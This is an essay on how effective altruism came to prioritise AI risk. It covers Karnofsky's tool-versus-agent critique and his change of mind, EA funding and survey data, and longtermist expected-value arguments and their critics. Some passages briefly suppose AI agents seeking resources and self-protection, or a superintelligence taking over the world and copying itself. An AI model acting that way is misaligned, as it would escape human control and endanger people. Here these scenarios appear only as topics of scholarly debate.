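GiveWell at first considered only charities with proven programs. In September 2011 it announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to riskier causes, which brought the Institute within its scope. The next year Karnofsky published a long post on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell still would not recommend the Institute. He had grown more critical since the interview. He now thought the Institute's case for its work was "both wrong and poorly argued," and that the work would increase the risk of extinction if it had any effect at all.

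Karnofsky's most influential objection was that the Institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, when it could be a tool. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the decision to the user. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. People could then use a very powerful tool to work out how to build a safe agent. If he was right, much of the argument that Bostrom published two years later would not apply, since a program without a final goal has no reason to seek resources or protect itself.

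Some supporters of the Institute had told Karnofsky that an AI able to rewrite its own code would inevitably become an agent. He answered that programmers could stop the rewriting after a set number of rounds and have a better tool at the end. Others said that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was better security. Here he gave up part of his objection. If competition leads people to build agents, the danger exists even though safer tools are possible, and the disagreement is only about how to prevent it.

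Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could design a safe agent in advance. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the Institute believed it had a watertight argument for its AI's safety and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. On this point he was more pessimistic about powerful agents than the Institute was.

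Karnofsky also objected to the scenario as a whole, which seemed to require a sudden jump to general AI. He thought that specialized programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it over 90 percent likely that the Institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would prove senseless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Much of the post was about the organization itself. Karnofsky criticized its lack of impressive endorsements, its resistance to measurable tests, and its apparent belief, without good evidence, that its people were unusually rational. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were correct or that the Institute had not answered them clearly in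 writing.

Karnofsky also rejected an argument he had often heard from supporters, that with so much at stake, even an infinitesimal chance that the Institute was right would justify a donation. He noted that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected this argument too, and thought people should donate only if the Institute was a strong organization with strong arguments. Karnofsky still considered existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for better organizations.

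### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in his public summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that he had gone from a skeptic of funding work on AI risk to an advocate of it (Karnofsky, 2016). According to his longer account, after moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people who worked in AI and heard more about their colleagues. Most of those colleagues had no interest in the Institute's concerns or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. By June 2014, he suspected that researchers were neglecting a problem on which work might already help.

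*Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message "very similar" to what the Institute had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, it received much favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky read other researchers' criticisms and did not find them compelling, and none of the criticisms used his distinction between tools and agents. His friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

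In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky's team had paused its own investigation to wait for the results. Reports from the conference convinced him that the strong, unpublished counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its statements were too broad to be one.

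The reaction to the book therefore mattered more to Karnofsky than its premises, most of which he already knew. If experts had a decisive reply, a bestseller on the subject should have brought it out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he began 80 percent sure that a strong counterargument existed, and thought the book and the conference had an 80 percent chance of bringing it to light. Hearing none should then lower his confidence to about 44 percent. But if busy researchers had only a 30 percent chance of producing it, his confidence should fall only to about 74 percent.

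Karnofsky's observations suggest that the second case deserves some weight. He wrote that successful AI researchers may not have had the time or inclination to think about long-term risks. He also concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the matter more than Bostrom and the Institute's staff. If so, the lack of a rebuttal from AI researchers removes a reason to doubt the argument but adds little support for it. The book's reception also cannot settle Goertzel's objection that Bostrom had shown catastrophe to be possible rather than likely.

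Other changes were more directly relevant to the argument. Karnofsky learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He realized that this method might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He also learned that programs trained by deep learning are extremely hard to inspect, whereas his tool was supposed to show the user its reasoning. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but had considered them unlikely.

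Karnofsky's opinion of the people making the argument also improved. The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, had become better organized. Its staff and Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford generally gave positive reasons for thinking the key scenarios reasonably likely, by which they sometimes meant a probability of at least 1 or 10 percent. A study of past philanthropy had also shown him that donors sometimes succeeded mainly by reasoning, without the regular feedback he used to think essential. He counted his changing social circle as a minor influence, since Beckstead was now his colleague and housemate.

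Even after accepting that the risk was real, Karnofsky was unsure whether to fund work on it. He worried that the publicity, and a large gift from Elon Musk, might have ended the neglect that made the cause attractive. His team then helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015, and commissioned a survey of the field. Karnofsky also changed his view of how soon AI might transform society. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for donors, though he admitted he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

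### The Oxford network

At Oxford, the people who founded effective altruism and the people who studied existential risk overlapped from early on. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Toby Ord was one of Bostrom's first choices for the Future of Humanity Institute. Singer's argument about distant children had prompted Ord to look for the most cost-effective charities and pledge to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met MacAskill, then a graduate student, and they talked for five hours about how much people should give and how best to give it. Giving What We Can followed.

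The most detailed record of this network comes from a critic of the movement, Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), she reports that Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Bostrom helped create the charity's first logo.

Beckstead connected the Oxford group with Karnofsky's. In 2010 he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, and the next year he won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute with part of his doctoral work. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism with Ord, MacAskill and Michelle Hutchinson. He finished his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, in 2013. Effective altruists now treat it as a founding text of longtermism, the view that improving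 the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Beckstead later worked at Bostrom's institute and then for Karnofsky.

The search for the movement's name began in October 2011, when MacAskill emailed the team at 80,000 Hours, a charity he had co-founded, asking for a word for someone who tries to live a high-impact life. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), he wrote that the current term, "do-gooder," "sucks." The charity first became known for advising people to take well-paid jobs and donate much of their income. Gleiberman notes that since 2016, AI and other existential risks have consistently topped its list of the world's most pressing problems.

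Early research at Bostrom's institute dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's mental abilities, although its staff also studied catastrophic risks. The institute turned more toward AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning advanced. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about catastrophic risks in general.

In 2020 Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risks for general readers. After the worst of the pandemic, Bostrom's institute moved into a building shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, also planned to give heavily to longtermist causes, but his business collapsed in late 2022 and customers discovered that he had defrauded them. By then the university had largely stopped the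 institute from hiring, and the institute closed in April 2024.

Effective altruists remained concerned about AI after the institute closed. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which returned to the idea that Bostrom had taken from Good. They saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and thought that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years.

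MacAskill, who had earlier helped found a charity against poverty, and Moorhouse argued that the intelligence explosion deserved broader preparation than Bostrom's control problem. They disagreed with the common view that everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or humanity intend. On that view, people will lose control forever if alignment fails, but can ask the AI to solve their remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that some problems will arise, or become much harder to solve, before such help is available. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power, or governments might have to decide what rights digital minds should have.

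### How far money and opinion moved

Karnofsky's organization has become the largest source of figures on the change. The organization, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it began supporting AI safety in 2015. It invites other donors to contribute to funds for particular causes, and reports that they gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Coefficient Giving has directed over $5 billion since 2014, including more than $1 billion in 2025.

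Only a modest part of this went to AI. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a secondary compilation, lists $336 million in grants for AI safety, about 8 percent of an overall total of just over $4 billion. Some single grants were large, such as the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI in 2017. The wiki puts spending on AI safety at roughly $46 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2024.

According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations from 2023 to 2025, an average of $100 million a year, and has committed $175 million for 2026. These grants are only part of its spending on global health. Effective altruism's largest funder has therefore added AI to the movement's older causes without abandoning them.

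The figure for AI safety probably understates the shift, because Open Philanthropy also paid to attract and train people who might work on catastrophic risks, and some of that money supported work on AI. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* explains that after the renaming, the organization split this program between a fund for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Anyone comparing totals across the years has to decide where to count the program's spending.

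Surveys of effective altruists show a larger change. In 2015, respondents clearly ranked global poverty first. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that it was still first in 2019, followed by research into which causes to prioritize and then AI. In 2024, about 70 percent of respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said this of global health and poverty. AI was in the highest category for 35 percent of respondents, compared with 30 percent for global health.

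The 2019 survey suggests that new members did not account for all of the change in the averages. Rethink Priorities found that 42 percent of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57 percent had left global poverty, and 54 percent had moved to the long-term future or to catastrophic and existential risks. Each group was nearly a quarter of all respondents.

People who are more involved in the movement favor longtermist causes more strongly. The first two rows below come from *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, which covers an earlier round of the survey, and the last two come from the 2024 round.

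| | More engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause | 47% | 26% |
| Gave their highest rating to a near-term cause | 13% | 31% |
| Average share of resources they would give to longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Average share they would give to near-term causes that help people | 29.6% | 45.8% |

This gap may exist because members become persuaded as they learn more, or because those who disagree drift away. The movement's organizations may also give more jobs and attention to people who already care about AI. The surveys cannot separate these effects, and they include only people who chose to answer.

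### Were these aims there from the start?

MacAskill has described the movement as being gradually persuaded. In 2022 he wrote that it took him "a long time to come around to longtermism," and that the idea of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first. Many journalists have described a similar change, in which donors who began by funding malaria nets turned to AI because of their own reasoning or the influence of new funders in the technology industry.

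Gleiberman thinks this reverses the order of events. She observed the movement's online forums for four years and analyzed 4,836 texts by its organizations, leaders and members. In her view, concern with AI and existential risk was present from the beginning, "hidden in plain sight." The public and new recruits heard mostly about poverty, while committed members discussed the program that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed as transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In a second paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism." Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became a critic, has also traced longtermism to transhumanism.

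The table sets Gleiberman's main examples beside documents that fit the story of persuasion.

| Year | Signs of an early interest in existential risk or transhumanism | Signs of later persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The Singularity Institute tells donors that no other cause would do more good with a small gift | |
| 2004 | Ord is working with Bostrom | |
| 2006 | Jason Matheny, who introduced Ord to health statistics for comparing charities, presents work on existential risk as the cheapest way to save lives | |
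| 2007 | Shulman posts a program on a utilitarian forum that closely matches later longtermism | GiveWell starts with charities that have proven programs |
| 2010 | Beckstead defends work on existential risk in public | Karnofsky declines to endorse the Singularity Institute |
| 2011 | Beckstead enters his work on existential risk in the Oxford contest | Giving What We Can's pledge is specifically to fight poverty in developing countries |
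| 2012 | MacAskill writes that new members often start with poverty or animals and then accept the case for existential risk | Karnofsky publishes his reasons for refusing |

Gleiberman is more convincing about when the Oxford founders encountered the argument. Ord and Beckstead knew the case for concern about existential risk before the movement had its name, and MacAskill was writing favorably about it by 2010, so they did not discover it late through Silicon Valley money. MacAskill's statement that he was slow to accept longtermism can still be true, because a person can call a cause promising years before putting it first, but his account omits how early he was discussing it.

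The evidence for a disguise is weaker. Nearly all of Gleiberman's examples come from public websites, where their authors often used their own names. She points out that Beckstead spoke to the press about poverty while he was writing about existential risk. But he was representing a group whose members pledged money against poverty, so he would probably have done the same whether or not he hoped to move them toward other causes. Ord's 2006 paper with Bostrom was about bias in applied ethics, with human enhancement as its main example. It connects Ord to a transhumanist theme but does not show that he was already worried about AI. Gleiberman accepts that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

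Karnofsky's case is the hardest to explain with her history. Shulman and Vassar pressed him on existential risk in 2007, as she would expect, but he resisted for years and publicly advised donors not to fund the best-known organization working on AI risk. He could be mistaken about his motives in his retrospective account, but he expressed the same doubts in his posts and interview from 2010 to 2012. He also led the organization that became the movement's main funder, so it made its largest grants for AI only after he changed his mind.

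If spending on poverty had been only a way to attract recruits, the leaders would have had less reason to continue it once the movement was established and AI had become a priority. Gleiberman suggests that they can still point to their work in poor countries to protect their reputation. But Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell for 2026 is 75 percent higher than the yearly average for the previous three years. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving renewed its support partly because it had re-examined the cost-effectiveness of the recommended programs, the kind of comparison GiveWell set out to make in 2007.

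## The view that the size of the future makes survival the first priority

Longtermists compare causes much as GiveWell compares charities, but they also count people who might live thousands or millions of years from now. Because there could be so many of these people, longtermists think preventing human extinction matters more than almost any other good work. As 80,000 Hours writes in *The case for reducing existential risks*, "our first priority should be to survive."

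The argument goes back to a comparison that Derek Parfit published in 1984, which Bostrom quotes in full. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater." With a world population of eight billion, a war that killed everyone would cause only 80 million more deaths than one that killed 99 percent. But it would also prevent everything that the survivors and their descendants might have done. The Earth should remain habitable for about another billion years, and if that period were a single day, civilization so far would have lasted less than a second.

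### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's comparison in his 2013 paper. He assumed that a typical life has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a person lives or whether that person already exists. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, they live 10¹⁸ years between them.
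2. At about 100 years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives.
3. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸.
4. Cutting the risk of extinction by that much therefore saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives.

An act that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.999999 percent would thus be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Bostrom considered this a conservative figure because it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both, he estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, and someone cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is still 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom, apparently through a slip, gives a figure ten billion times smaller.)

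Nick Bostrom concluded that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should usually try to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok and presented it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

Bostrom had used similar reasoning in 2003 to argue for putting safety before speed. Delay wastes stellar fuel that a more advanced civilization could use to support enormous numbers of people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1 percent of the time available, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of that length. Applied to superintelligence, this reasoning favors waiting even for a small gain in safety.

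### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions are how a society or a donor should spend money that isn't restricted to one cause, and which career a person should choose. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argued that such claims may hold for fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose.

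Greaves and MacAskill took as their standard for near-term good mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they noted that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence between 1 and 10 percent. They assumed only 0.1 percent over the coming century, and estimated that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. That would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. A hundred dollars, a ten-millionth of that sum, would lower it by at least one in a trillion.

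The number of lives this saves depends on how many people the future would otherwise contain. The table gives the expected lives saved by $100 under three of their estimates of that number. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, as some other mammal species have.

| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
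| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, every long-term project in the table easily beats bed nets. On their lowest estimate, only AI safety work does, so readers who doubt that humanity will settle space have to rely on the cause with the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids and work out how often they strike, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

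### The objection from later risks

Bostrom's sum credits an act that prevents one catastrophe with all 10¹⁶ future lives. Humanity would have to survive every later danger as well for those people to exist. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

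(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the sum is 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, which comes to 4v. If all of this century's risk were removed but later risks stayed the same, this century would be worth a full v and the future after it would still be worth 4v. Even complete success would therefore raise the total only from 4v to 5v, a gain of one century's worth of value.

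Removing this century's risk adds v to the value of the future, whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 2 percent per century, for example, removing it for this century raises the future's value from 49v to 50v. A lower risk makes the future more valuable but leaves less risk to remove. Thorstad therefore concludes that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason to regard a given reduction as astronomically valuable. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20 percent in every century, and 0.5v if it is 2 percent.

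If a billion people live 100 years each, v equals a billion lives. At a constant risk of 20 percent, surviving this century is worth 5v, or five billion lives. Reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point then saves 50 expected lives, rather than Bostrom's 100 million. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, an account of another of Thorstad's papers, reports his more general view that leading calculations omit important quantities and so inflate the value of reducing risk.

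Even so, AI safety could be a better use of money than nets. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20 percent, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 cuts the risk by one in a trillion, which would save 0.05 lives, twice as many as the nets. That advantage is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and a slightly more pessimistic estimate of what AI safety work achieves would reverse it. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

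Thorstad also considers whether more generous assumptions could restore the large numbers. One is that work done now would make later centuries safer too. At a starting risk of 20 percent, an act that cut the risk by 90 percent in every future century would be worth 45v. Another is that later centuries will be more valuable because more people will live in them. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing this century's risk is worth 5v. The gain is 45v if value grows with the square of that number, and 605v if it grows with the cube. Cubic growth might occur if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, but they would have to start soon. Thorstad points out that demographers expect the population to shrink.

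Others question the assumption that the risk is so high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, starts from the 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction that the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2006 review of climate change. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this figure was at least ten times too high. Stern's figure is about 9.5 percent per century, which makes surviving this century worth about 10v, while a tenth of his annual figure makes it worth about 100v. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should use the average value, about 55v, which is much closer in proportion to Ng's result than to Stern's. Uncertainty about future risk therefore tends to raise the value of survival, because the possibilities in which humanity lasts longest contribute most to the average.

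### The time of perils

Longtermists who think the present risk is high can also reply that it will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilizations pass through a "time of perils" when they gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those which learn to limit this power become safe. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity and holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

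Suppose that the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the later centuries are together worth 999v, which brings the total to 1,000v. The chance of surviving is 80 percent, so the future is currently worth 800v. Removing this century's risk would raise that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v, compared with a gain of v when the risk was constant.

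The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of removing all of this century's 20 percent risk under different assumptions, calculated with Thorstad's formula.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
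| 5 | 8.8v | 83v | 820v |
| 10 | 3.6v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 | 1.0v | 1.0v | 1.0v |

Thorstad illustrates the pattern with a person who faces a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life will follow, it makes sense to do a great deal to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

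Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall, and finds none of them strong enough:

- **Wisdom.** Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. Greater unity, for example, would give governments more reason to protect everyone. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so for them a united world would make survival at most twenty times as important.
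- **Wealth.** In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who grow richer gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. However, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about extinction fear new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.
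- **Space settlement.** Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

### Superintelligence as danger and protection

A fourth reason is that AI itself might end the time of perils. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. For effective altruists who follow Bostrom, this is the most important reason, since superintelligence in the argument both accounts for much of the present danger and might make humanity safe for a very long time.

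Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low risk once humanity has safely reached technological maturity. Few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, people would live in many separate colonies, and they would have superintelligent advisers to help them foresee threats. They might also be able to solve global coordination problems. The singleton, or single world authority, he describes in *Superintelligence* could stop anyone from starting a war or releasing an engineered disease.

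Greaves and MacAskill explain why such protection might last. They describe a superintelligence that could copy itself, watch every part of society and keep its goals indefinitely. They use this example to show that a bad outcome could be permanent, but a superintelligence with good goals would have the same abilities. If one arrived this century, the dangerous period could be very short, which is the most favorable case in the table. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then save the people alive at the time and bring humanity into the safe period.

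There is no direct evidence that a superintelligence would keep the risk of extinction low. It would need enough power to prevent other catastrophes, and its goals would have to stay good for thousands of years. Bostrom mentions hostile extraterrestrials as a danger that might remain. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also suppress every attempt to replace it. Greaves and MacAskill count a permanent dictatorship supported by AI among the outcomes to avoid, so a low risk of extinction would not by itself make the future good.

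The argument also depends on AI becoming extraordinarily powerful. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that machines would improve themselves fast enough to become that powerful. If he is right, AI is less dangerous than Bostrom feared but also less likely to bring lasting safety. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that longtermists often name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the danger from AI weaken their wider case.

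A longtermist does not have to be confident in the time of perils, however. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the version with one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 percent. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. To bring the value back down close to v, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very improbable, not just poorly supported.

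Reaching Bostrom's original figure is much harder. His 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last ten million centuries, which is likely only if the later risk averages no more than about one in ten million per century. Ord's estimate of natural risk alone is a thousand times higher. If natural risk stayed at that level and every other danger vanished, humanity could expect to last about a million years. Lasting ten million centuries would therefore also require space settlement or some other protection against natural disasters.

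### Tiny probabilities of huge payoffs

Multiplying small chances by large values leads to a well-known problem called Pascal's mugging. In a story that Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. A person who simply maximizes expected value therefore seems bound to hand over the wallet.

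Greaves and MacAskill call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism, and regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Many people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand.

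Their first reply is that avoiding fanaticism has problems of its own. Nick Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas studied long chains of gambles in which each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly raises the prize. Suppose each step lowers the chance by 1 percent of its current level and multiplies the prize by ten. Each trade looks sensible, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is about two in a billion. Anyone who accepts every trade and ranks the options consistently must prefer this long shot to the certain prize at the start. The alternative is to hold that at some step no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

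Greaves and MacAskill also argue that these chances are not all that small. They estimate that spending $1 billion would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. People regularly take precautions against smaller risks, for instance by wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride that carries a one-in-a-million chance of death. But at the same rate, a single donor's gift of $10,000 would have a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that few everyday decisions depend on chances that small.

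This reply covers the chance of preventing a catastrophe, but the chance that the future will be enormous may also be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario tends to determine the whole estimate. A 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes at least 10³² expected lives, 100 million times their main figure. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) finds that the longtermist case looks robust for people who don't mind relying on such chances, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on them. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead as thinking it overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving a billion years. If that chance is even a few percent, the argument does not depend on tiny probabilities.

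### Whether extra lives count

Nearly all the lives in Bostrom's sum belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Some philosophers deny that their absence is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have not missed anything. The 10¹⁶ lives would therefore not count in the calculation. Extinction would still be terrible for those it killed, which supports a separate case for reducing the risk.

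Greaves and MacAskill answer that superintelligence could change the future and still leave it heavily populated. A machine that took over the world might create a vast population of digital minds to carry out its plans, and a dictator with AI might want countless human followers. Large numbers of people would then exist in any case, and work on AI could make their lives better. Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* that this argument avoids the dispute over whether adding good lives makes the world better. It is also a reply to philosophers who think that human life does more harm than good. They might not want to prevent extinction, but they should still want to improve a future that will be full of people anyway.

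The answer fails if the machines that replace humanity are not conscious. Bostrom describes a future in which such machines build a rich and powerful civilization with nobody there to enjoy it. If an AI killed everyone and left that world behind, most of the loss would again be lives that never began. Whether conscious machines would count as humanity's successors is a further question.

A strict person-affecting view raises another difficulty. Choices about AI would affect who meets, who has children and when, so different people would exist in the better future and the worse one. Nobody in the worse future could complain that they would have been better off in the other, since they would not have existed in it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, yet governments clearly ought to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. A view that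 could not explain this would be hard to accept.

Critics have also questioned whether benefits to different people add up. Some moral theories hold that a very small benefit to each of many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one person. Work on existential risk only slightly improves any particular future person's prospects, while a mosquito net may save a child's life. Greaves and MacAskill point to voting, and to fighting in the Second World War, as duties that arise from tiny benefits to each of many people. They admit that neither duty requires someone to give up the chance to save many identified lives. Karri Heikkinen, in a paper for the Global Priorities Institute, argues that Greaves and MacAskill have not shown such theories to be clearly mistaken, and that longtermists would do better to argue against these theories than to try to accommodate them.

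Bostrom also offers reasons for preventing extinction that do not involve adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams thought people owe some loyalty to the shared human project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope of a more just society. People may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. These ideas appeal to many who reject Bostrom's arithmetic, but they leave open how much humanity's survival should count against the lives the same money could save now.

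The arithmetic also depends on a life mattering equally whenever it is lived. If people discounted well-being by 1 percent a year simply because it lay in the future, a life a thousand years from now would count about one 21,000th as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail at even a modest rate of this kind. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and 38 percent of the specialists in one survey favored a rate of zero.

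### Ignorance of long-run effects

Even people who want to help the far future may not know how. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages with the same aim. Encouraging science might have been the best thing to do, but this person might well have tried to spread Christianity by force.

In everyday choices, unknown effects do not matter much. A trip to the shops may change who is born centuries later, but there is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so the possibilities cancel out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety work is different because it has a definite aim, and it would be too pessimistic to think it as likely to backfire as to succeed. Most effects of an action fade or become impossible to trace, but they think AI safety work could have lasting effects by changing the chance of extinction, which is permanent, or of control by a superintelligence,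 which might be nearly so.

Work meant to reduce the risk from AI might raise it instead, as Karnofsky feared the Singularity Institute's would, and this is still a serious problem. Suppose a program has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future, $100 would still save 10 lives on average instead of 100, but it would save none if the chances were even.

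Their other figures are open to similar doubts. They work out how pessimistic someone would have to be for nets to save more lives for the same money. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.001 percent chance that $1 billion would prevent it, $100 spent on AI safety would save only an expected 0.001 lives. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious and that there is little evidence to limit which numbers a sensible person may choose.

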